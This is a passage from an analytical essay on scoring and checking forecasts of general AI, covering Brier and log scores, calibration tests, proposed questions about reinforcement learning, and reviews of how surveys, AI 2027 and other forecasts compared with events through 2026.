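Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*) − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *ō*)²

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and how often the events happened. Resolution measures discrimination by how far the frequency of events at each forecast probability differs from the overall frequency.

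| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Clara | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. It equals the score of someone who always states the overall share of events that happen, so *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats it as the benchmark a useful forecast has to beat. Uncertainty also makes scores on different sets of questions hard to compare. If only one event in ten happens, a person who says 10% every time scores 0.09, which is better than Ben's score and requires no insight into any single event. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits Jochen Bröcker with extending the split from the Brier score to every proper scoring rule.

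A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. If Ben believes that an event has a 70% chance and states *q*, his expected Brier score is

0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)²

The last term is zero only when *q* is 0.7, so any other answer makes Ben's expected score worse. This would not be true if the rule used the gap without squaring it. Ben would then expect a score of 0.42 if he honestly said 70% and 0.30 if he claimed to be certain. Since lower scores are better, he would do better by exaggerating.

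Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is −ln(*f*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it doesn't. It penalises extreme confidence in a wrong forecast much more heavily than the Brier score does. If general AI arrives by 2030, a sceptic who said 10% will get a Brier score of 0.81 and one who said 1% will get 0.98, while their logarithmic scores will be 2.3 and 4.6. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) recommends the logarithmic score for rare catastrophes, because a forecaster who dismisses one that then happens should be penalised heavily. Neither rule does much to offset rewards from outside the scoring. A company head whose early date attracts investors has little reason to care about a Brier score that nobody can calculate until 2031.

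### One event cannot test a probability

Someone who gives RL a 20% chance of reaching general AI by 2030 will get a Brier score of 0.64 if it does and 0.04 if it doesn't. Neither score will show whether 20% was the right figure, because a calibrated forecaster could get either. The outcome could prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Tetlock and colleagues make the same point about nuclear war, which did not happen between 1997 and 2022. The annual risk may have been tiny, or it may have been 5%, which would still have left about a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without a nuclear war.

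Splitting the claim into yearly questions does not provide more independent tests of calibration, because a single arrival date settles them all. A forecaster could give ten probabilities, one for arrival by the end of each year from 2027 to 2036. If general AI arrives in 2029, the answers for the last eight years are all "yes".

Sarma and colleagues call this the calibration problem. They add that most past predictions about AI timelines were informal, with vague targets, and that nobody tracked them systematically. They cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analyzed 95 such predictions and could not distinguish the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from earlier forecasts that had failed. This is a good reason not to trust a date just because an expert gave it, but it doesn't prove that the dates still in the future are wrong.

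### How many questions a test needs

Ben's perfect calibration on only ten questions is weak evidence that he is a well-calibrated forecaster. If the events he calls 80% likely each really had a 60% chance, at least four out of five would still happen about a third of the time.

Telling low probabilities apart takes many more questions. Imagine testing someone who gives 10% to each of a long list of independent events, when the true rate might be 20%. By convention, testers accept a 5% chance of rejecting a forecaster who is calibrated and a 20% chance of missing one who isn't. The number of questions they need is then

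*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 85

If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 85 events a 10% chance, eight or nine should happen, and there is only about a 4% chance that 14 or more will. If the true rate is 20%, about 17 should happen, and the chance of 14 or more is above 80%. Larger errors take far fewer events to detect, and eight are enough to tell a rate of 10% from one of 50%.

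These figures assume independent events, and events in AI are far from independent. A better training method could raise scores on a dozen benchmarks in the same month, and a shortage of chips could hold them all back. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 85 questions are worth about nine. Writing more questions of the same kind barely helps, since the result can never exceed 1/*r*, which in this case is ten. A forecaster would have to spread the questions over many years and several unrelated subjects, and then much of the record would not be about AI.

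### Whether short-range skill carries over

Even a record of hundreds of independent questions would cover only short-range ones, and Sarma and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that calibration on those would carry over to general AI. First, a question such as whether a model will pass 90% on a named benchmark by a named year is precise and near-term, while the arrival of general AI is vague and may be distant. Second, AI researchers aren't necessarily good at forecasting, superforecasters don't necessarily know much about AI, and no data show which kind of expertise matters more for this question. The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) had already listed the link between short-range and long-range calibration as something for researchers to establish.

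Few researchers have checked long-range forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reports one attempt, in which Fye and co-workers found that 38–39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or longer. The longer-range forecasts failed more often, but this does not show that they were poorly calibrated, because a forecaster who had given each of them a 14% chance would have been calibrated.

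Tetlock and colleagues have the most useful data, because their forecasters stated probabilities. They asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Some forecasters specialised in the subject, and the others were educated generalists. By 2022 the researchers could score all the forecasts. As a baseline, they used the score from always forecasting the true frequency of events for the period, which nobody could have known in advance. The table gives the Brier scores.

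| Subject and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, specialists forecast better than generalists at both five and 25 years. Almost all of their advantage was in discrimination, which resolution measures. Averaged over the three periods, resolution was 0.046 for specialists and 0.023 for generalists, while miscalibration was 0.002 and 0.003. Both groups were well calibrated, so calibration alone would have been a poor basis for choosing between them.

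The follow-up *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) measured discrimination directly, as the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing gives 50%. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, discrimination fell only from 98% to 97% for the nuclear specialists and from 93% to 89% for the generalists. On borders, it fell from 86% to 75%.

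This is evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it rests on few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero, so the study cannot show whether people can tell a 1% risk from a 5% one. The researchers acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

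They also extrapolated the decline in accuracy beyond 25 years and estimated that the nuclear specialists would beat always forecasting 50% even a century ahead. That is a low bar, because always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, while always forecasting that no country would change scored 0.12 at 25 years.

The result is also hard to apply to general AI, because the forecasters answered the same kind of question at every range. Someone who goes from predicting next year's benchmark scores to predicting general AI in 2030 changes both the range and the kind of question. In the follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues discuss the political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion that expertise helps most when events have fairly regular causes. Building a nuclear weapon has well-defined requirements, while borders change for many different reasons. General AI seems more like border changes, since researchers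 don't agree on which steps it requires.

More recent evidence comes from the 2022 tournament on existential risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. It compares each participant's accuracy on those questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, so the more accurate short-range forecasters gave neither consistently higher nor consistently lower estimates of the long-range risks. This doesn't show whether their skill carries over to long-range questions, because nobody knows yet whose long-range estimates are right. The questions that end in 2030 should allow a first comparison of short-range and medium-range accuracy.

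Two forecasters could also predict benchmark scores equally well and still disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect general AI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks are a poor measure of how much progress remains. It describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that general AI is decades away.

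### What a testable forecast needs

A forecast first needs fixed criteria for judging it. Open Philanthropy notes that many historical long-range forecasts are too imprecise to grade, and that even a precise one may depend on information that is private or unreliable. Tetlock and colleagues use a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. One way to pass is to name a judge. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The answer will be easy to check, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology. Claims about RL are also hard to judge because only the developer has the copy of the model from before RL, so the rules must state in advance what happens if the developer refuses to share it.

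A single probability for 2030 also leaves most of a forecaster's view unstated. A forecast should cover all dates, including "never". Tetlock and colleagues recommend asking first whether the event will ever happen, and then when it will happen if it does. Someone might give an 80% chance that RL will eventually reach general AI and, if it does, a 25% chance that it will do so by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 60% by 2065, with 20% left for never. This person might tell a journalist that their median date is 2040, even though they see only a 40% chance of arrival by then.

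A forecaster's probabilities for different dates must be consistent with each other. The probability that general AI has arrived can never fall as the date moves later, but a probability that rises too slowly can also need explaining. From the end of 2026, a 20% chance by the end of 2030 is equivalent to about 5.4% a year. If that rate continued, the chance by the end of 2035 would be about 39%. A forecaster who says 22% is implying that, if general AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, it has only a 2.5% chance of arriving in the following five years. They may have a reason, such as a belief that the easy gains from RL will be exhausted by then, but they should be able to give it.

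Tetlock and colleagues found that most people who started at 10% or more raised their later figures by less than a constant rate would imply. They also suggest that forecasters whose figures were more consistent with one another were more accurate. Even perfectly consistent figures can be wrong, and the evidence for the link is weak because expertise made no statistically significant difference to consistency.

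Every revision needs a date, and the old figures must stay on the record. Suppose a forecaster says 20% for 700 days, moves to 90% for the last 30, and the event happens. Their final forecast scores 0.01, but their average score over the whole period is 0.61. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that works partly in this way. A recent round repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040 that the panel was first asked in the summer of 2025.

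Dated revisions also allow a rough test that doesn't require waiting for general AI. If a forecaster revises correctly, the squares of their changes should add up, on average, to no more than *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. From 20%, that is 0.16. A forecaster who moves between 20% and 50% ten times accumulates 10 × 0.3², or 0.9. Someone who revises correctly has at most an 18% chance of reaching a total that high, so the swings suggest, but don't prove, that the forecaster overreacts to news.

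### Three questions about RL

Benchmark scores rise with pretraining and inference compute as well as RL, so questions about benchmarks in general would provide little information about RL. The following three questions are about RL itself, and each has a deadline of 30 September 2028.

> Researchers give a language model RL only on mathematics and code. Will expert graders prefer its research plans in at least 65% of comparisons with those of a copy that had the same training except for the RL?

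The graders would not know which model wrote which plan, and both models would use the same number of tokens. A result near 50% would suggest that RL on checkable problems does little for work that is hard to check, as many sceptics expect.

> In an RL training run of at least 100,000 GPU-hours, will the last tenfold increase in training raise the model's score by at least ten percentage points?

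The test would be a set of office tasks that were unpublished when the model's training data ended, with a fixed number of tokens per task. The model would have to score below 70% before the last tenfold increase, so that it had room to improve. Ord reads the o1 chart as showing that each tenfold increase added about 16 points in a mathematics competition. Khatri and colleagues have already done a run of this length, so a well-funded group could afford the experiment.

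> Will a system that learned by RL alone, without human-written text or recordings of human behaviour, score at least 50% on ARC-AGI-3 with the test's neutral software?

An auditor would have to inspect the training data. A "yes" would be good evidence for the approach Silver's company has chosen, but weaker evidence about RL on top of a language model.

The questions about research plans and office tasks should be void if nobody runs the experiments. Researchers might also publish only flattering results, so it would be better for a funder to commission both experiments in advance and promise to release all the results. The ARC-AGI-3 question needs no such rule, because the answer is "no" if no system has achieved a qualifying score by the deadline.

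Forecasters should state how each answer would change their probability for 2030. Someone at 20% might give a 40% chance that the graders will prefer the RL model's plans, and say they would move to 35% if that happens and to 10% if it doesn't. Weighted by the chance of each answer, those figures average to the starting 20%, as they should.

### What a good record would justify

A forecaster who met all these requirements and answered enough independent questions could claim to be calibrated on questions of that kind. If their resolution was also high, they could claim to know something beyond the base rates. It would be reasonable to give their view of 2030 more weight than that of someone with no record. Tetlock and colleagues argue that giving a good record no weight would require certainty that past skill has stopped mattering, and nobody has grounds for that certainty. How much more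 weight to give is a matter of judgement, since the evidence on long-range skill comes mostly from forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders.

The forecaster could not claim that their 20% for 2030 is itself calibrated, or that a rival with an equally good record who says 3% must be wrong. The outcome will be evidence for one forecast over the other, but much stronger evidence if RL reaches general AI by 2030 than if it doesn't. If it does, the forecaster will have given that outcome nearly seven times the probability the rival did, whereas if it doesn't, the rival will have given that outcome only about 1.2 times the probability the forecaster did (97% against 80%). So even if the rival's 3% is much closer to the truth, the outcome will probably provide very little evidence of it.

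## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Nobody can score a forecast of general AI by 2030 yet, but some dated forecasts about test results, company revenue and unsolved mathematics can now be checked. Since 2025, forecasters' errors have mostly been underestimates of how fast models would improve on tests. Forecasts that AI would have little effect on the wider economy have been right so far.

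### Dates given before 2012

Armstrong and Sotala found in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) that experts' dates for general AI look no different from those of non-experts or from past failed predictions. They reduced each of 95 predictions made since 1950 to a single year, using the midpoint of any range given. Predictions were often 50 years apart. The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years ahead, made in 21 of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 they attributed to others. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

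Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently identified experts using a column on how people arrived at their dates. It marked 62 predictions as based on "expert authority", so experts who gave reasons were counted as non-experts. Ray Kurzweil and four other well-known figures appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, but the finding is still cited, including by Sarma and colleagues in 2026.

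Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, and this time the groups differed. Among people working specifically on general AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% were for more than 75 years ahead. The figures were 27% and 23% for other AI researchers, and 13% and 50% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

People closer to the subject tended to predict earlier dates, but this doesn't show that they knew more. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts, and that early dates are more likely to be published.

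The resemblance to past failures is also weak evidence. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so no prediction could have come true by then, and only those whose dates had passed could have failed. The 15 failures show that some people were too early, but we can infer little from them about the 80 predictions whose dates were still to come.

### Surveys of researchers

Surveys reduce the publication problem because they can include researchers who would never have announced a date. The research group AI Impacts has run four since 2016. In the first, 352 researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. About six years later, Scott Alexander reviewed the results in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* and judged that, overall, the researchers had got the speed of progress "just right".

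The same surveys ask when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, the median date for a 50% chance moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024.

The four dates show how forecasts have changed, but it is too early to say whether any of them was accurate. The respondents changed between surveys, so the repeated moves in one direction don't necessarily mean that individual forecasters were slow to react to evidence. The 2023 survey recruited from six conferences and journals instead of two. In 2024 only about 10% of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented. As in 2023, the answer also depended on the wording of the question.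 When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the median date was 2098 instead of 2042.

### Test scores in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI analysed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. The group was unusual in that most were fairly new to the field and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. If enthusiasm for AI leads to exaggerated forecasts, this group should have overestimated progress.

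| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
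| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Of the two low forecasts, the one for revenue had the larger relative error. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI estimates that an up-to-date figure would have raised even the more optimistic forecasts to only about $19 billion. The forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

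More cautious groups did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than AI company heads predict when they say superintelligence is imminent.

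In late 2025, the panel's median expert forecast that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, which was about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

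A reader's comment under that report makes the miss look smaller. The hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant five correct solutions. The best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two correct solutions, so they were off by about three problems.

The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panel members forecast the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3 hours from the public, 3.4 from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude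 Mythos. That exceeded the public's median forecast and was within 25 minutes of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

The median expert was in effect forecasting a sharp slowdown. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 255 days is about 1.2 doublings, or one doubling roughly every 216 days. That is slower than any of the rates METR had published in January, including the one that goes back to 2019. Those rates are for 50% success, but if the 80% horizon grew as fast as METR's rate since 2024, it would reach about 11 hours by the end of the year.

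The experts also expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, although growth at the rate they forecast for 2026 would reach that in the autumn of 2027. Some may have had a reason to expect progress to slow further, and many may have picked a plausible year without working out what it implied.

Forecasters have underestimated AI test scores before. The Forecasting Research Institute found this error on three tests in its 2022 tournament on existential risks. An analyst at Open Philanthropy found it in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, where participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The error therefore seems specific to tests, since people who thought AI in general was moving slowly would have underestimated the other measures too.

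### Unsolved mathematics

The largest apparent error is in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Hours before the announcement, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpoge had released AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying their unusual approach, and OpenAI denied having had access to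 their work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied more of the idea than the announcement suggests.

On 20 November Alpoge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished independent technical checks by 27 November and that the proof passed all the main ones.

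Neither result is settled. Todd writes that the Navier–Stokes solution has not been formally validated and that validation could take several years. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, has not recognised the Riemann proof. A computer check can show that each step follows from the previous ones, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement it proves correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

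Whether these results would beat a forecast also depends on how the forecast was worded. The LEAP question was when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem, and the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. Alpoge's proof would count if it is correct. But Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires that the AI work independently and that the solution be published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters, and no result has met that standard yet.

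If at least one of the proofs is correct, the result is a surprise, but a researcher whose median was 2054 might still have given a 5% or 10% chance to a solution by 2027. Todd gave 7% for December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". A single surprise can't show that his 7% was unreasonable, since unlikely things do happen, but together with the other surprises it suggests that many people misjudged how quickly mathematical ability was improving. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who expected such fast progress, though Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

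### A forecast about RL

Most of these forecasts concern AI in general, but one by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research depended on RL. In early 2025, he thought it fairly plausible that companies would scale up RL enough to make progress very fast that year, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, August 2025), he wrote that this might have meant a model with a time horizon of eight hours at 50% success by then.

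Companies had greatly expanded RL, and OpenAI had released GPT-5, but Greenblatt saw no very large jump. He put METR's doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024. He suspected that this improvement might be a single step up from the release of OpenAI's o3, followed by growth at the older rate.

He therefore lowered his probability that AI could automate all AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. His odds fell from 0.33 to 0.18, so he treated the evidence as about half as likely if automation was coming by then as if it wasn't. His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, partly because steady progress also made him more confident that the trend would last.

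Greenblatt gave two main reasons for the change. He thought there was only about a 25% chance that models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, since the length of tasks they could complete would have to double every 96 days. He also expected it to take substantially more than a year to go from there to automating research engineering, and longer still before AI could do all of AI research.

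Greenblatt's new central forecast was that the time horizon at 50% success would double about every 170 days, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. If two weeks means 80 working hours, this implies a horizon of about 7 hours in early May 2026, but METR's figure for Claude Mythos was at least 16 hours. The forecast implies about 15 hours for November, by which time the best models had reportedly reached about a working week.

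Greenblatt hoped for faster progress in 2025 than occurred, and his revised forecast was too slow. The revision was reasonable given the evidence he had, but some of that evidence changed in January 2026, when METR's new set of tests gave a faster trend for largely the same models. Anyone who revises a forecast with every new measurement will sometimes be reacting to the measuring method rather than to AI progress.

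The quicker trend contradicts Greenblatt's forecast of 170 days, but it doesn't show that RL caused the fast progress a year later than predicted, because OpenAI's pretraining also improved much faster in 2026.

### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI automating programming and then reaching superintelligence within about three years. It gives enough figures and dates to be checked. The group's own follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall. A pace of 50% would mean that events took twice as long as in the scenario.

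The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. In the scenario, models scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. But its yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on how one combines these results. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group averaged by category so that the seven predictions about computing power would not dominate. That seems sensible, and since it made the scenario look less accurate, the group is unlikely to have chosen the method to flatter itself.

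Other forecasts were harder to grade. On the time horizon, progress ran at 104% of the pace in the group's timelines model, but at only 66% of the pace in its published graph, which contained an error. A strict judge would grade the graph, since that is what readers saw. The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was very low. In a comment quoted by Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors attributed this mostly to the group lowering its estimate of the initial speed-up, rather than to slow growth since then.

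In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. If the pace was 65% over the first nine months and 80%, the midpoint of the new range, over all 16, it was close to 100% in the last seven. That assumes the group measured the pace in the same way both times, which is doubtful.

These percentages don't measure calibration, because the scenario was a single detailed story with no probability attached. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the writers wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its overall timing was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. A pace of 80% shows that an aggressive story was not far off over 16 months, mostly on developments that come well before superintelligence.

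The group's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then slightly earlier. The August update estimates when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The median estimates are November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

These dates rest partly on a simple extrapolation. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their unaided speed. He thinks this gain doubles every five months and that the milestone corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

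The starting figure, which is how much AI speeds up work today, is very uncertain. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average speed-up of 4 times, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its figures were too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 lengthens the forecast to about 33 months and moves the date a year later, to May 2029.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

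In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies had been mostly too optimistic.

Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he had forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within the ranges he had given and two were much too slow. Five forecasts are too few to test his calibration, because someone whose 80% ranges were perfectly calibrated would get three or fewer out of five right about a quarter of the time, even if the questions were independent.

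He gives two reasons for his errors. Early in 2025, nobody could be sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. When a test is still very hard for models, the same amount of progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% later raises it from 10% to 20%, but he had tended to expect a score closer to 12%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

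Todd says the company heads were too optimistic "only a little", because things they expected in six months took between six and 18. That is generous, since 18 months is three times as long as they expected. If the same ratios applied to a claim that general AI is three years away, the wait would be between three and nine years.

AI companies' boldest forecasts are only now reaching their deadlines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes how Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists a forecast by Elon Musk of general AI by the end of 2026. A ranking that includes these two forecasts could be much less favourable to the companies.

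### Which forecasts get counted

Organisers of forecasting contests prefer to ask about tests on which models still score badly, because questions about nearly mastered tests are dull. Companies then work hard to raise scores on the tests that people watch. Both habits make fast rises more likely in the record, and a forecaster who applies the average speed of technical progress to such a test will usually underestimate the scores.

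The options a survey offers can also affect the answers. The LEAP panel had to divide its probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) argues that even the slow option described something close to general AI. Anyone who expected less than that had no accurate option, so people with very different expectations could all have given "slow progress" a high probability.

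Selection also affects which forecasters get attention. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an essay about what AI would look like in 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got almost all of it right. The exceptions include US restrictions on chip exports, which came in 2022 rather than 2024 as he predicted, and AI-written propaganda, which was less of a problem than he expected. The essay is impressive, but the praise comes from Scott Alexander, who worked with him on *AI 2027*. People also remember the essay because it succeeded. If 100 people write such essays and each has a 2% chance of doing this well by luck, the chance that at least one of them will is 87%. Kokotajlo's later forecasts are a fairer test, because people were already watching him when he made them.

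The forecast errors on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon are also not independent, because anyone who wrongly expected the trend to slow would have forecast too low on all three.

### From test scores to general AI

The LEAP experts who underestimated AI progress on these tests also forecast late dates for general AI. They give an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree it exists. If that happens, their median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Including the 20% chance of no such agreement, the overall chances are about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The definition is demanding, since a system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

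If forecasters underestimated progress on tests and got their date for general AI by extending test scores, there is good reason to think that date is too late. The inference is much weaker for people who, like Ege Erdil, put little weight on tests. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 forecast the 2025 test results about as accurately as people who expected it later.

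Suppose that in 2025 someone expected models to master FrontierMath in 2030 and reach general AI in 2040. Models came close to mastering FrontierMath in 2026, four years early. This person could keep the ten-year gap and move general AI to 2036, or keep 2040 and widen the gap to 14 years, concluding that the test measured less than they had thought.

Evidence from outside the tests can help to choose between these responses, but it is mixed. Revenue has grown faster than almost anyone forecast. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that it passed $100 billion by July. Most LEAP members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. These results favour moving the date earlier.

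On the other hand, Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. This was an easy forecast, because economies seldom change much in 18 months and general AI could exist for some time before it affected national statistics. The lack of effects still counts against the idea that AI that masters very hard tests will soon do most people's jobs. Moving the date part of the way, to 2037 or 2038, seems more reasonable than keeping it or moving it the full four years.

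Some forecasters moved their dates later while test scores were rising quickly. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasters in 2025 expected general AI in about five years, around 2030. By February 2026, their median was 2033. Greenblatt and the *AI 2027* group also moved their dates later during 2025. These forecasters already expected fast progress, so a year of fast progress could still fall short of their expectations, even though it exceeded those of the LEAP experts.

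The latest revision came in November 2026, when Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, raised his probability of general AI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Inc. Russia links the change to that month's results in mathematics and physics, many of which have not yet been independently checked. A rise from 50% to 65% is justified by evidence that is nearly twice as likely if general AI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. That ratio may be too high for a mathematical proof, because many sceptics also expect rapid progress in mathematics.

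## Why informed people still disagree, and how they can argue well

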